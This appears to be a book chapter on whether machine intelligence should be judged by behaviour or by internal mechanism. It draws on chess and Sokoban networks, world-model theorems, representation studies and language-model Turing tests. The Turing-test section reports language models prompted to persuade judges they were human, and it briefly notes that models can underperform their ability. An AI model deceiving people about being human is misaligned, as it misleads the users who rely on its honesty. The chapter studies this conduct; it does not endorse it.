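In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to judge chess moves without exploring what might follow them (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*). A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program tunes until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. This one had 270 million parameters.

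The examples came from Stockfish, a chess engine that does search. The researchers took 10 million games that people had played online and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in every position, estimating the player's chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict these estimates.

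For each legal move, the program gives the network the current position and that move, and the network returns a predicted chance of winning. The program then plays the move with the highest prediction. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do.

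The program compares every legal move and selects one by a criterion. That is a search by the definition we have used so far, though it looks only one move deep and people describe it as chess without search. The researchers also trained a small version to name Stockfish's top move directly, without comparing moves. It solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, while a small version that graded each move solved 83%. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since there are about thirty graded moves for every top move.

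The lack of a longer search caused problems when the network was winning easily. It would give several moves a nearly 100% chance of winning, and because the program kept no plan from one turn to the next, it could wander between different ways of winning and sometimes throw the game away. The researchers got a little help with finishing games from Stockfish, a conventional search program. They checked with it whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%, and played its choice if it agreed that those moves were winning.

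### Did the search move into the training data?

The new network can fairly be compared with AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero solved 95.6% of 10,000 puzzles when it explored 400 simulated continuations before each move, and the network solved 95.4%, although AlphaZero was stronger over whole games. Someone who looks only at the puzzle scores will rate the two about equally intelligent, while someone who equates intelligence with search will put AlphaZero well ahead. Someone who thinks, like Newell and Simon, that intelligence means going more or less straight to the answer might prefer the network.

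A defender of search can reply that the search took place earlier, in Stockfish, and that the network only passes on the results. The network would then be like the navigation device whose list of routes a planner had compiled.

This is partly right, because the network had nothing to learn from without Stockfish's 24 years of computing. But a list only covers the positions on it, and almost every new chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has graded. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the puzzles appeared in the training data. The network also has only about one parameter for every 57 graded moves. It must have learned patterns that hold in positions outside its training data, which makes it more like the rules for long multiplication than a list of products.

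Human masters also depend on past work. Newell and Simon reported that much of a master's skill is stored knowledge of perhaps 50,000 patterns, each of which suggests what to do. A master learns these patterns partly by analysing games, including games that other people analysed first. When she later sees a good move at a glance, we still credit her with intelligence, even though she relies on earlier analysis.

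The origin of the network's skill doesn't count against it, but a failure to cope when familiar patterns don't apply might. Its teacher, Stockfish, which uses search, solved 99.8% of the same puzzles and was about 400 rating points stronger in games. This is a difference in behaviour, so a defender of the external view can accept it as a reason to rank Stockfish higher.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

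All this assumes that a network doesn't search if its programmers didn't write a search, but it might have learned to search during training. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found the first good evidence that something like this had happened in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

Researchers studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search. Without the search, the network still played at over 2600 on Lichess. Each of its 15 layers computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about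 the rook's move before White moves the knight.

A probe, a small formula trained to read White's second move from the network's activations, found the square where the piece would land in 92% of puzzles. A probe trained the same way on an untrained network found it in 15%.

But a network could contain this information and not use it. To test this, Jenner and colleagues slightly altered each puzzle, for example by removing one piece, so that the original solution no longer looked as good. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they chose the square of the future move, such as h4, the odds the network gave the correct first move typically fell by a factor of about 6.5, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 13%. Copying the activations for whichever unrelated square had the largest effect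 would lower it only to about 37%.

They also found a component that carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type in the network, reduced the probability of the right move from 50% to 18% or less.

This was strong evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compared several lines, which search requires.

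In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) picked 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave roughly equal probabilities. When he disturbed the square where one line would continue two turns later, the network often became more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it was weighing where each line led. He also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh turn, counting both players' turns.

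Cruz says he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The difference may not be sharp. If a pattern-matcher represents two sequences of moves and its choice depends on where both lead, it does much of what a search does. Cruz suggests trying the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns would help less.

More recent work makes the network look less like Deep Blue. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network into simpler components and traced which ones affected each candidate move. They found that the network processes rival moves largely in parallel, through separate pathways. In one position, White could give checkmate at once with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, and a pawn capture 35.8%. It seems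 to have given too much weight to defensive considerations around one of the pawns. A program that checked every legal move for mate would have found the queen move.

A network can also play better without anything like a deeper search of possible moves. Maia, a chess network with no search program, imitates human players of a chosen rating, using the same parameters at every rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that when Maia plays at a higher rating, later layers contribute more to spotting knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once.

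### Finding the answer and playing something else

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at a middle or late layer but no longer did so at the final layer. Among the puzzles in this group that ended in checkmate, about half required only two moves.

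Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 of the puzzles and found that the network's look-ahead was still working much as usual. In 87% of them the solution involved giving up material, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The last few layers seem to favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

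Like the rats that never found food in their maze, the network had worked out something that its behaviour didn't show. But the rats had no motive to show what they had learned, and it is hard to say the same of Leela's network, because its training rewards it for matching the results of a search. On these puzzles, that search would have put 93% of its weight on the correct move. Someone who counts the network's look-ahead as intelligence will say that it solved the puzzles but made a mistake in reporting the solution. On the external view, it failed the puzzles, although its response to a small adjustment might be a reason to credit it with more capacity than its moves suggest.

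The study also shows a limit to what we can conclude from looking inside a network. A researcher who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to play the winning move.

### Pushing boxes

The best evidence of a search that nobody programmed comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which you push boxes onto targets. You can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner may make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned to play on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Its designers trained it with rewards alone and gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no planning procedure.

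Before looking inside the network, the researchers decided that to count as planning, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes on its internal activations to predict whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

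The paths also changed while the network was computing. In one example, it started with a short route for a box, dropped it when it proved impossible, and built a longer one. The network extended several paths at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. By altering the activations that represented a plan, Bush and colleagues could make the network carry out a different one.

This network also does better with more time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), another study of this type of network, cites an earlier finding that showing the network a puzzle's starting position ten times before it moved raised the share of puzzles solved by 4.7%. We would expect extra time to help a system that is still working on a plan, but not one that has looked up the answer.

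These results make it harder to use search as a test of intelligence. A network may search even if nobody programmed it to, and we can't easily tell from its moves whether it does. Researchers have also begun to look for planning inside language models, where it is harder to say what the right plan would be.

### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to explain intelligent action by an inner act of this kind at all. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the idea that to act intelligently is to do two things, first considering what to do and then doing it. His argument, applied to chess, goes like this:

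1. Suppose a move is intelligent only if the player first considered what to play.
2. Considering is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly. A player may spend ten minutes on irrelevant lines.
3. Stupid considering wouldn't make the move intelligent, so the considering has to be intelligent.
4. By the first step, it is intelligent only if the player first considered how to consider.
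5. The same goes for that earlier act, and so on for ever, so nobody could ever make an intelligent move.

Ryle concluded that intelligent action doesn't need a separate first step of planning. An intelligent player does one thing, which is to play chess with care and a readiness to respond to whatever comes up. A witty person can make a good joke without planning it first.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor answered by rejecting the third step. Fodor (1968) imagined a little man in your head who looks up instructions whenever you want to tie your shoes. The little man explains nothing if he needs all your abilities. But the instructions can break the task into simpler ones, such as taking hold of the left lace, and those into simpler ones still, until they require no understanding. Dennett described a committee of little men, each more stupid than the person they make up. Each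 little man is made up of a committee of even more stupid ones, and those at the bottom have jobs so simple that a machine could do them.

Deep Blue is a good test of this reply because we know what its steps were. It chose a move by listing the legal moves, trying each one, scoring the resulting positions and keeping the best. It scored a position by adding and subtracting numbers, and found the best by comparing two numbers at a time and keeping the larger. Someone who had never heard of chess could do any one of these steps with a pencil. Deep Blue really did consider its options before moving, and its moves were good because of this, but it didn't need any earlier consideration to get started.

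In the complete Leela engine, the regress also ends at the choice of which lines to explore. That choice seems to require intelligence, since Newell and Simon say that for a system with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". But the network suggests which moves the search should explore, and although it may do some looking ahead of its own, as we saw, its work consists entirely of simple arithmetic.

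The reply therefore answers Ryle's regress argument. It shows that intelligence could consist in an inner process of considering, but not that it does. Ryle may still be right that some intelligent performances involve no prior considering, and a network that played chess well purely by recognizing patterns would be an example.

The reply also creates a difficulty for the internal view. Block's list machine also breaks down into simple steps, such as comparing letters and moving to the next row. If every program consists of steps that need no intelligence, anyone who thinks only some programs are intelligent has to say which arrangements of steps make a program intelligent.

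### Intelligence as a kind of computation

In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Brock (2024) proposes, as a starting point, that intelligence is a subset of all possible computations, distinguished by certain properties. He thinks the mechanism should be easier to describe than the behaviour, because an agent can behave in endlessly different ways as its surroundings change, while the mechanism producing that behaviour stays much the same.

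He uses "computation" broadly to mean any physical process that contributes to an agent's behaviour. A soft robot hand that moulds itself to a cup computes its grip as much as a chip would. A governor, the spinning device that regulates a steam engine, also computes, and so does a thermostat. His account of intelligence therefore depends on which properties distinguish intelligent computation from other kinds.

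Brock suggests that intelligent systems might combine different kinds of computation, as animals combine the work of nerves with the mechanics of their bodies. Their parts might also interact in ways that nobody specified. For instance, when researchers grafted an eye onto a tadpole's tail, the eye grew a connection to the nervous system and the tadpole began to respond to what the eye detected. Part of the computation might also take place in their surroundings.

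None of these properties seems to separate the chess programs in the right way. Deep Blue, AlphaZero and DeepMind's network all run on ordinary digital chips, and none has a body. Brock could say that none of them is intelligent. He could also say that such a property isn't essential, since he allows that one kind of computation might be enough.

To discover the right properties, researchers would presumably study systems they already consider intelligent and look for what these have in common, but they would have to choose those systems largely by their behaviour. Brock himself describes intelligence, as distinct from cognition, in terms of how computations "produce behavior that solves problems and achieves goals". His proposal explains intelligence by a system's internal properties but still relies on behaviour to identify what needs explaining.

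He avoids calling it a definition because the properties are still unspecified, and he admits that researchers may never agree on a fixed set. Different agents might rely on different properties and still produce the same behaviour, much as AlphaZero and DeepMind's network solve nearly the same share of puzzles. In that case, he writes, we might have to settle for saying that intelligence is "just a form of complex computation". That description would still exclude Block's list machine, whose processing is very simple, but it would be hard to explain why it didn't include a weather-forecasting program.

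## Whether outward performance fixes what is inside a system

Brock relies on behaviour to pick out the systems whose insides are worth studying, but behaviour can also establish part of what is inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that reliably reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, as the rats that had learned their maze did.

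The theorem addresses an old dispute about whether intelligent behavior requires an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model", and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them. Researchers have since trained many capable agents without giving them a model, including the network that learned to push boxes in Sokoban. If the theorem applies to such an agent, the agent has acquired a model anyway.

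### Goals, depth and regret

Suppose a robot in a house is always in one of a finite number of states, such as being in the hall, and always has a finite number of actions to choose from, such as pushing the kitchen door. The door sticks, so a push gets the robot into the kitchen with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. In general, *P* is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. In the theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities. The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, that the robot has at least two actions and always knows which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other.

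A goal can be a single outcome to bring about now, on the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such outcomes, or a choice between sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that might go wrong, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

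A goal-conditioned agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns the next action. Nobody expects such an agent to be perfect, so the theorem uses a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*,

chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

Here δ is the failure rate. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

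Given such an agent, we can work out every *P* from its choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticking door, with a δ of 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth for goals up to depth 101, and within about 0.02 for goals up to depth 1,001. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but at depth 1,001 it still gives an estimate within about 0.065. So an agent can be quite bad at long tasks and still have to contain a good model.

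The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, the permitted error at depth 101 with a δ of 0.1 is almost 0.005, several times the probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

To find out what the robot's choices imply about the door, we give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first and then get through the door at most *k* times in ten pushes, or turn right first and then get through more than *k* times in ten pushes. It returns to the hall between pushes, however long that takes. Its first turn shows which option it is trying for, so we don't need to watch the rest.

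| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect robot switches from right to left when *k* reaches 7. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from 7 and divide by the number of pushes, 10, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

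An imperfect robot may switch at slightly the wrong place. With a δ of 0.2 it still has to switch at 7, because choosing left at 6 would give it a 0.35 chance of success instead of 0.65. With a δ of 0.5 it might switch anywhere from 6 to 8. The proof requires only that the agent do well on goals of this kind, not on every goal of the same depth.

The formula gives no useful limit for goals of depth one, so Richens and colleagues prove separately that the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead put no limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, a robot would choose the front door over the back door if the front opened 90% of the time and the back 80%, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 20% and 10%.

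The guarantee is also weaker when a system has only one aim. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that the best policy for a single reward doesn't contain full information about the environment, and measures how much it does contain. This fits the thermostat, which does one job well without a world model.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers then recovered a model from each agent's choices and compared it with the real probabilities. The average errors included these:

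| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

More experienced agents gave better models, and deeper goals improved the models most when the agent had more experience. The procedure also worked better than the theorem guarantees. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so no useful regret bound held and the formula gave no guarantee of accuracy, but the errors were still small because the agents did well on average.

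But these agents chose their actions by consulting a model they had learned, although the procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent already has. The claim that a capable agent must contain a model even if it has no explicit one depends on the proof.

### Agents that toss coins or can't see where they are

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the theorem's assumptions. The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, which left open whether an agent could avoid learning about the world by choosing at random.

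An agent can't hide its preferences by randomizing if it always has more than half the best possible chance of success. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two halves of every goal always has at least half that chance, and its choices reveal nothing about which half is likelier to succeed. To do better, it has to favor the likelier half whenever the difference is large, and we can find the point where its preference changes. The error in the estimate we get from that point still shrinks as goals get deeper, but its upper bound is looser than for an agent that doesn't randomize.

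The second extension covers environments that the agent can't fully observe. Suppose every room looks the same to the robot. Cifuentes proves that the probabilities can still be read from its choices, and admits that this is counterintuitive, since the robot may never know where it is. This works because the goals take no skill to carry out. There is no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually get back to the hall and push the door again. It only has to get the first turn right, and the right turn depends on the odds.

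This result also relies on stating the goals in terms of where the robot really is, so the robot can reach a goal without noticing. If we stated the goals in terms of what the robot observes, and every room looked the same, the best choices wouldn't depend on the probabilities, so we couldn't recover the probabilities from those choices. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. So the extension is correct, but we can conclude less from it than its title suggests about robots that can't see where they are.

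Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. "At most seven successes in ten pushes" covers 968 different orders of success and failure, but it is enough to have the robot choose between two simpler goals, such as succeeding once or failing several times in a row. Suppose that at the cellar door the robot would rather try for three failures in a row than for one success, but would rather try for one success than for four failures in a row. Then the probability that a push opens the door must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

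In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents are general enough for the theorem to apply. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that decides only from its goal and present state will do worse than that rate on some goal, though the goal may be very deep. They therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time. An online shopping agent may depend heavily on knowing what happens when it logs in but have a completely wrong model of pages it never needs, so its success determines only the part of its model that covers logging in.

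### Information without search

The theorem lets us infer from an agent's performance what information it contains, but it doesn't require the agent to compare plans. A large enough lookup table, with the right action for every situation and goal, would satisfy all the theorem's conditions. We could look up the table's actions for different goals about the door, note where they switch from right to left, and recover the probability.

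The navigation device with the stored routes is a simpler case. Its row for the trip from home to the station goes through the market, the lane and the bridge. Someone who had never seen the town could infer from this that the lane exists, and that going through the market is a quicker way to the bridge than the direct road. With enough rows they could reconstruct much of the map, even though the device only copies out rows.

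So someone who thinks intelligence consists in search can't use the theorem to judge whether a system is intelligent. The theorem is more useful to someone who thinks intelligence consists in having a world model, but they have to accept that the table has one too.

A system also needn't use the information that an outsider can extract from it. A scientist can work out past droughts from a tree's rings, though the tree doesn't use that record. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because tree rings don't steer the tree, while something inside the agent must make its choices fit the probabilities. But that something could be thousands of separate habits, none of which represents the door. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it.

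Richens and colleagues recover the real probabilities, which a story we made up about the agent would match only by luck. This is a reason to think the model is more than such a story, even though, as Hanson pointed out, we can explain any behaviour as optimizing some preferences. Some older theorems don't give us this reason. They show that anyone whose choices are consistent behaves as if they had certain beliefs and desires, which may have nothing to do with the real world.

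Richens and colleagues make a similar complaint about the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats as the ancestor of their result. The theorem's slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They say it shows only that a good regulator follows a fixed rule, which might be to do the same thing in every situation.

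The newer theorem helps the external view in one respect, because it lets an outsider learn something about a system's contents without examining its internals. But this approach can miss an excellent model if the agent plans badly with it. The agent's choices would then be poor evidence of what it knows, and researchers might learn more from its internal activity.

### Two ways to draw a skull

The theorem does not specify how a system organizes its information. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this organization can differ between two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

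Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows everything the network does. A single answer from a chatbot, by contrast, is one of a vast number of possible outputs.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors picked the ones they liked from 15 pictures, and the program made variations on the networks behind them. Nobody had set out to breed a skull. For the second network, the researchers kept the same arrangement of neurons, replaced the connection strengths (the weights) with random numbers, and used a standard training method to adjust them until the colours matched, so the two skulls look the same.

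Because the networks take only positions as inputs, the researchers could also draw a picture of what each neuron does. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are disorderly, and the two sides match only in the final output. It seems to have learned the left and right halves separately.

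Next, the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and most changes left the skull recognizable. In the trained network, every change they tried only distorted the picture. They chose which examples to print, but published the full set.

The trained network was still less orderly when Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. This answers the objection that its order might be found in combinations of neurons. A better objection is that these are toy networks, each of which learned one picture. The researchers accept this, and say that more data or another way of training might produce tidier networks. But they suspect that a network's history matters more than the training method. The skull's ancestors became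 symmetrical long before any looked like a face, so later changes could build on the symmetry.

The two networks are close to a real example of Block's two systems that behave alike but work differently, except that neither network is intelligent. They show that even a system's complete behaviour doesn't determine its internal structure. They don't show whether that structure matters for intelligence, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it does because it affects what a system can learn. They compare two students who both do brilliantly in a mathematics Olympiad, only one of whom ever discovers anything new.

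Their evidence for this is suggestive but indirect, because it comes from changing weights by hand, which isn't the same as teaching the network. If small changes to a network produce sensible new skulls, a training program that works by small changes should teach it a new face more easily.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it hadn't seen, scoring above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

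The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by treating them as ellipses, decades before Newton explained them by a force. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, the researchers trained it a little further, this time to give the force on each planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our own solar system and asked for the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances in a usable way should have found this easy, because the force is proportional to

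*m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. The researchers then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. When they gave a simpler program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

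They found something similar with Othello, a board game in which players place tiles on a grid. Networks that had learned from lists of moves nearly always suggested legal ones. But when the researchers trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to suggest legal moves. Networks whose guesses on unfamiliar tasks depended more on the true board were also better at learning new tasks, such as saying which player had more tiles.

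None of this contradicts the theorem. The orbit network can't act on the planets, and it learned only one task. Like the agent with a single aim, it needed only enough information for that task.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distance is unlikely to find a law that depends on it.

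Liu and colleagues gave a similar network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with small errors. It now fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it developed internal representations of the force, as in Newton's account. With a long history, it could extend a curve through the old points, but with only a few positions it had to work out how the planet's motion was changing. So networks of this type can learn about gravity, but we can't tell from good predictions whether a particular one has.

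### Differences that no test has shown yet

Suppose a space agency has both of Liu's networks, and they have predicted every orbit equally well. Then a collision knocks a planet onto a new path. The network that calculates forces needs only a few positions from after the collision to predict the new orbit. The one that fits ellipses would probably make errors for longer, because most of the positions in its history come from the old orbit. Someone could have predicted this difference by looking inside both networks, but would have had no reason to prefer either based on their past predictions alone.

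Outsiders have a good practical reason to look inside a system, because two systems can match on every test so far and still differ in what they learn next or in what they do when conditions change. Some conditions are too dangerous or expensive to test, and others haven't arisen yet, as with the plotting brick that has a million years to wait. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) draws a similar lesson from Kumar's work, that two internal representations can be equivalent for everything we observe and still imply different results when somebody intervenes.

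A defender of the external view can accept all of this. If we open the two orbit networks to learn what they will predict after a collision, we are still concerned with behaviour. A careful external view covers what a system would do in new situations as well as how it did on past tests. On this view, the networks differ in their dispositions, and their insides are evidence of that difference. Vafa and colleagues exposed their network's weakness without opening it, by giving it a new task and observing what it did.

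This reply works for the orbits, but it is harder to apply to the skulls because the two networks already agree on every input. The defender has to count training as an input too, and say that the networks would respond to it differently. That seems reasonable for people, since a lesson reaches a pupil through the eyes and ears, and we count learning quickly as part of what a clever pupil can do. It is less obvious for a network whose weights are adjusted by an outside program, which is a bit like operating on the pupil's brain. And if changing a single weight also counted as an input, then rewiring an inert brick until it could talk would count as one too.

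Even if we count training, the argument from future behaviour doesn't apply to Block's case. His list machine has a sensible reply ready for any lesson that a judge could type within the hour. Someone who knows this and still calls the machine unintelligent can't be basing that judgment on doubts about its future replies.

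## The dispute over language models

Nobody can build Block's list machine, but engineers have built language models that can hold a conversation. A language model is a large neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually gets further training that rewards helpful or correct answers. It is far too small to store a reply for every possible conversation. Researchers know a lot about what these models do and a little about how they do it, and they disagree about whether to judge the models' intelligence by their behavior or their internal computation.

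### Five minutes with a judge

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the version of the test in which a judge compares a machine with a person directly. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, a judge exchanged typed messages with two partners at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

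The language models played with one of two prompts, or sets of instructions. The short prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The long prompt added a character, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, writes very short messages and doesn't know much about the world. Some judges also met ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. The judges took the machine for the human in these shares of games:

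| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the character | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with the character | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |

With the character, GPT-4.5 scored 73% overall, which means that judges usually picked it over the real person as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%, so the judges must have had a slightly wrong idea of how people write. Some of those who picked ELIZA did so because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

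Telling GPT-4.5 to act like a teenager who doesn't know much doubled its overall score, from 36% to 73%. The prompt is unlikely to have made the model more intelligent. It changed how the model tended to behave without changing what it was able to do. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and a partner's not knowing something was among the reasons that most often accompanied a correct verdict. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to seem human. Models sometimes perform below their ability in other settings too, so their outputs can understate what they are able to do.

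*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from the imitation game itself. The figures are commonly mistaken for a pass mark he set for five-minute conversations.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran the test in Finland, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. With so few games, though, the researchers could easily have missed a modest ability among the judges to spot the machine.

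Machines did worse at passing as human when they had to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to dialogues classified about 73% of them correctly. This result is better evidence about synthetic voices than about intelligence. Turing had his players type so that their voices wouldn't matter.

### Proofs

Mathematics is better evidence of ability because a proof's validity does not depend on the impression it makes on a judge. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that by September the company had announced a solution, reached in 88 hours, to the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

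Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

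Alpöge guided the approach, at least until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so one could ask how to divide the credit. A LessWrong commenter suggested dividing credit between Jesus and Paul by asking what one would have done without the other. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years without Claude, which suggests that Claude deserves a large share, though nobody has reported what Claude would have done without Alpöge.

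The mathematician Steven Strogatz asked whether a proof tells us anything about how the model found it. He was discussing the unit distance problem with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview that took place before the Riemann proof. The solution joined two parts of mathematics in a new way, which mathematicians would greatly admire in a person. But Strogatz wondered whether this might be easy for a system that has read everything, since trying enough connections may occasionally produce a solution by luck.

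Mitchell was willing to call the result creative, but it also reminded her of an early discovery program by Douglas Lenat, whose definition of intelligence mentions an immense search space. His program generated hundreds of combinations of mathematical ideas, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones from many worthless ones. In Newell and Simon's terms, the program was the generator and the person was the test. Mitchell wanted to know how many wrong paths the new model had tried, and how it determined when it was on the right one.

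Lean settles only part of that question. It can reject an invalid step, but it can't identify which of the many valid steps lead towards the Riemann hypothesis. With even ten valid choices at each step, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of a hundred steps, too many to find a proof by luck. So something must have guided the search very well, and since Alpöge fell behind, much of that guidance presumably came from the model. The proof doesn't show whether the guidance came from comparing plans, recognizing patterns as chess masters do, or both.

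### The case for judging by performance

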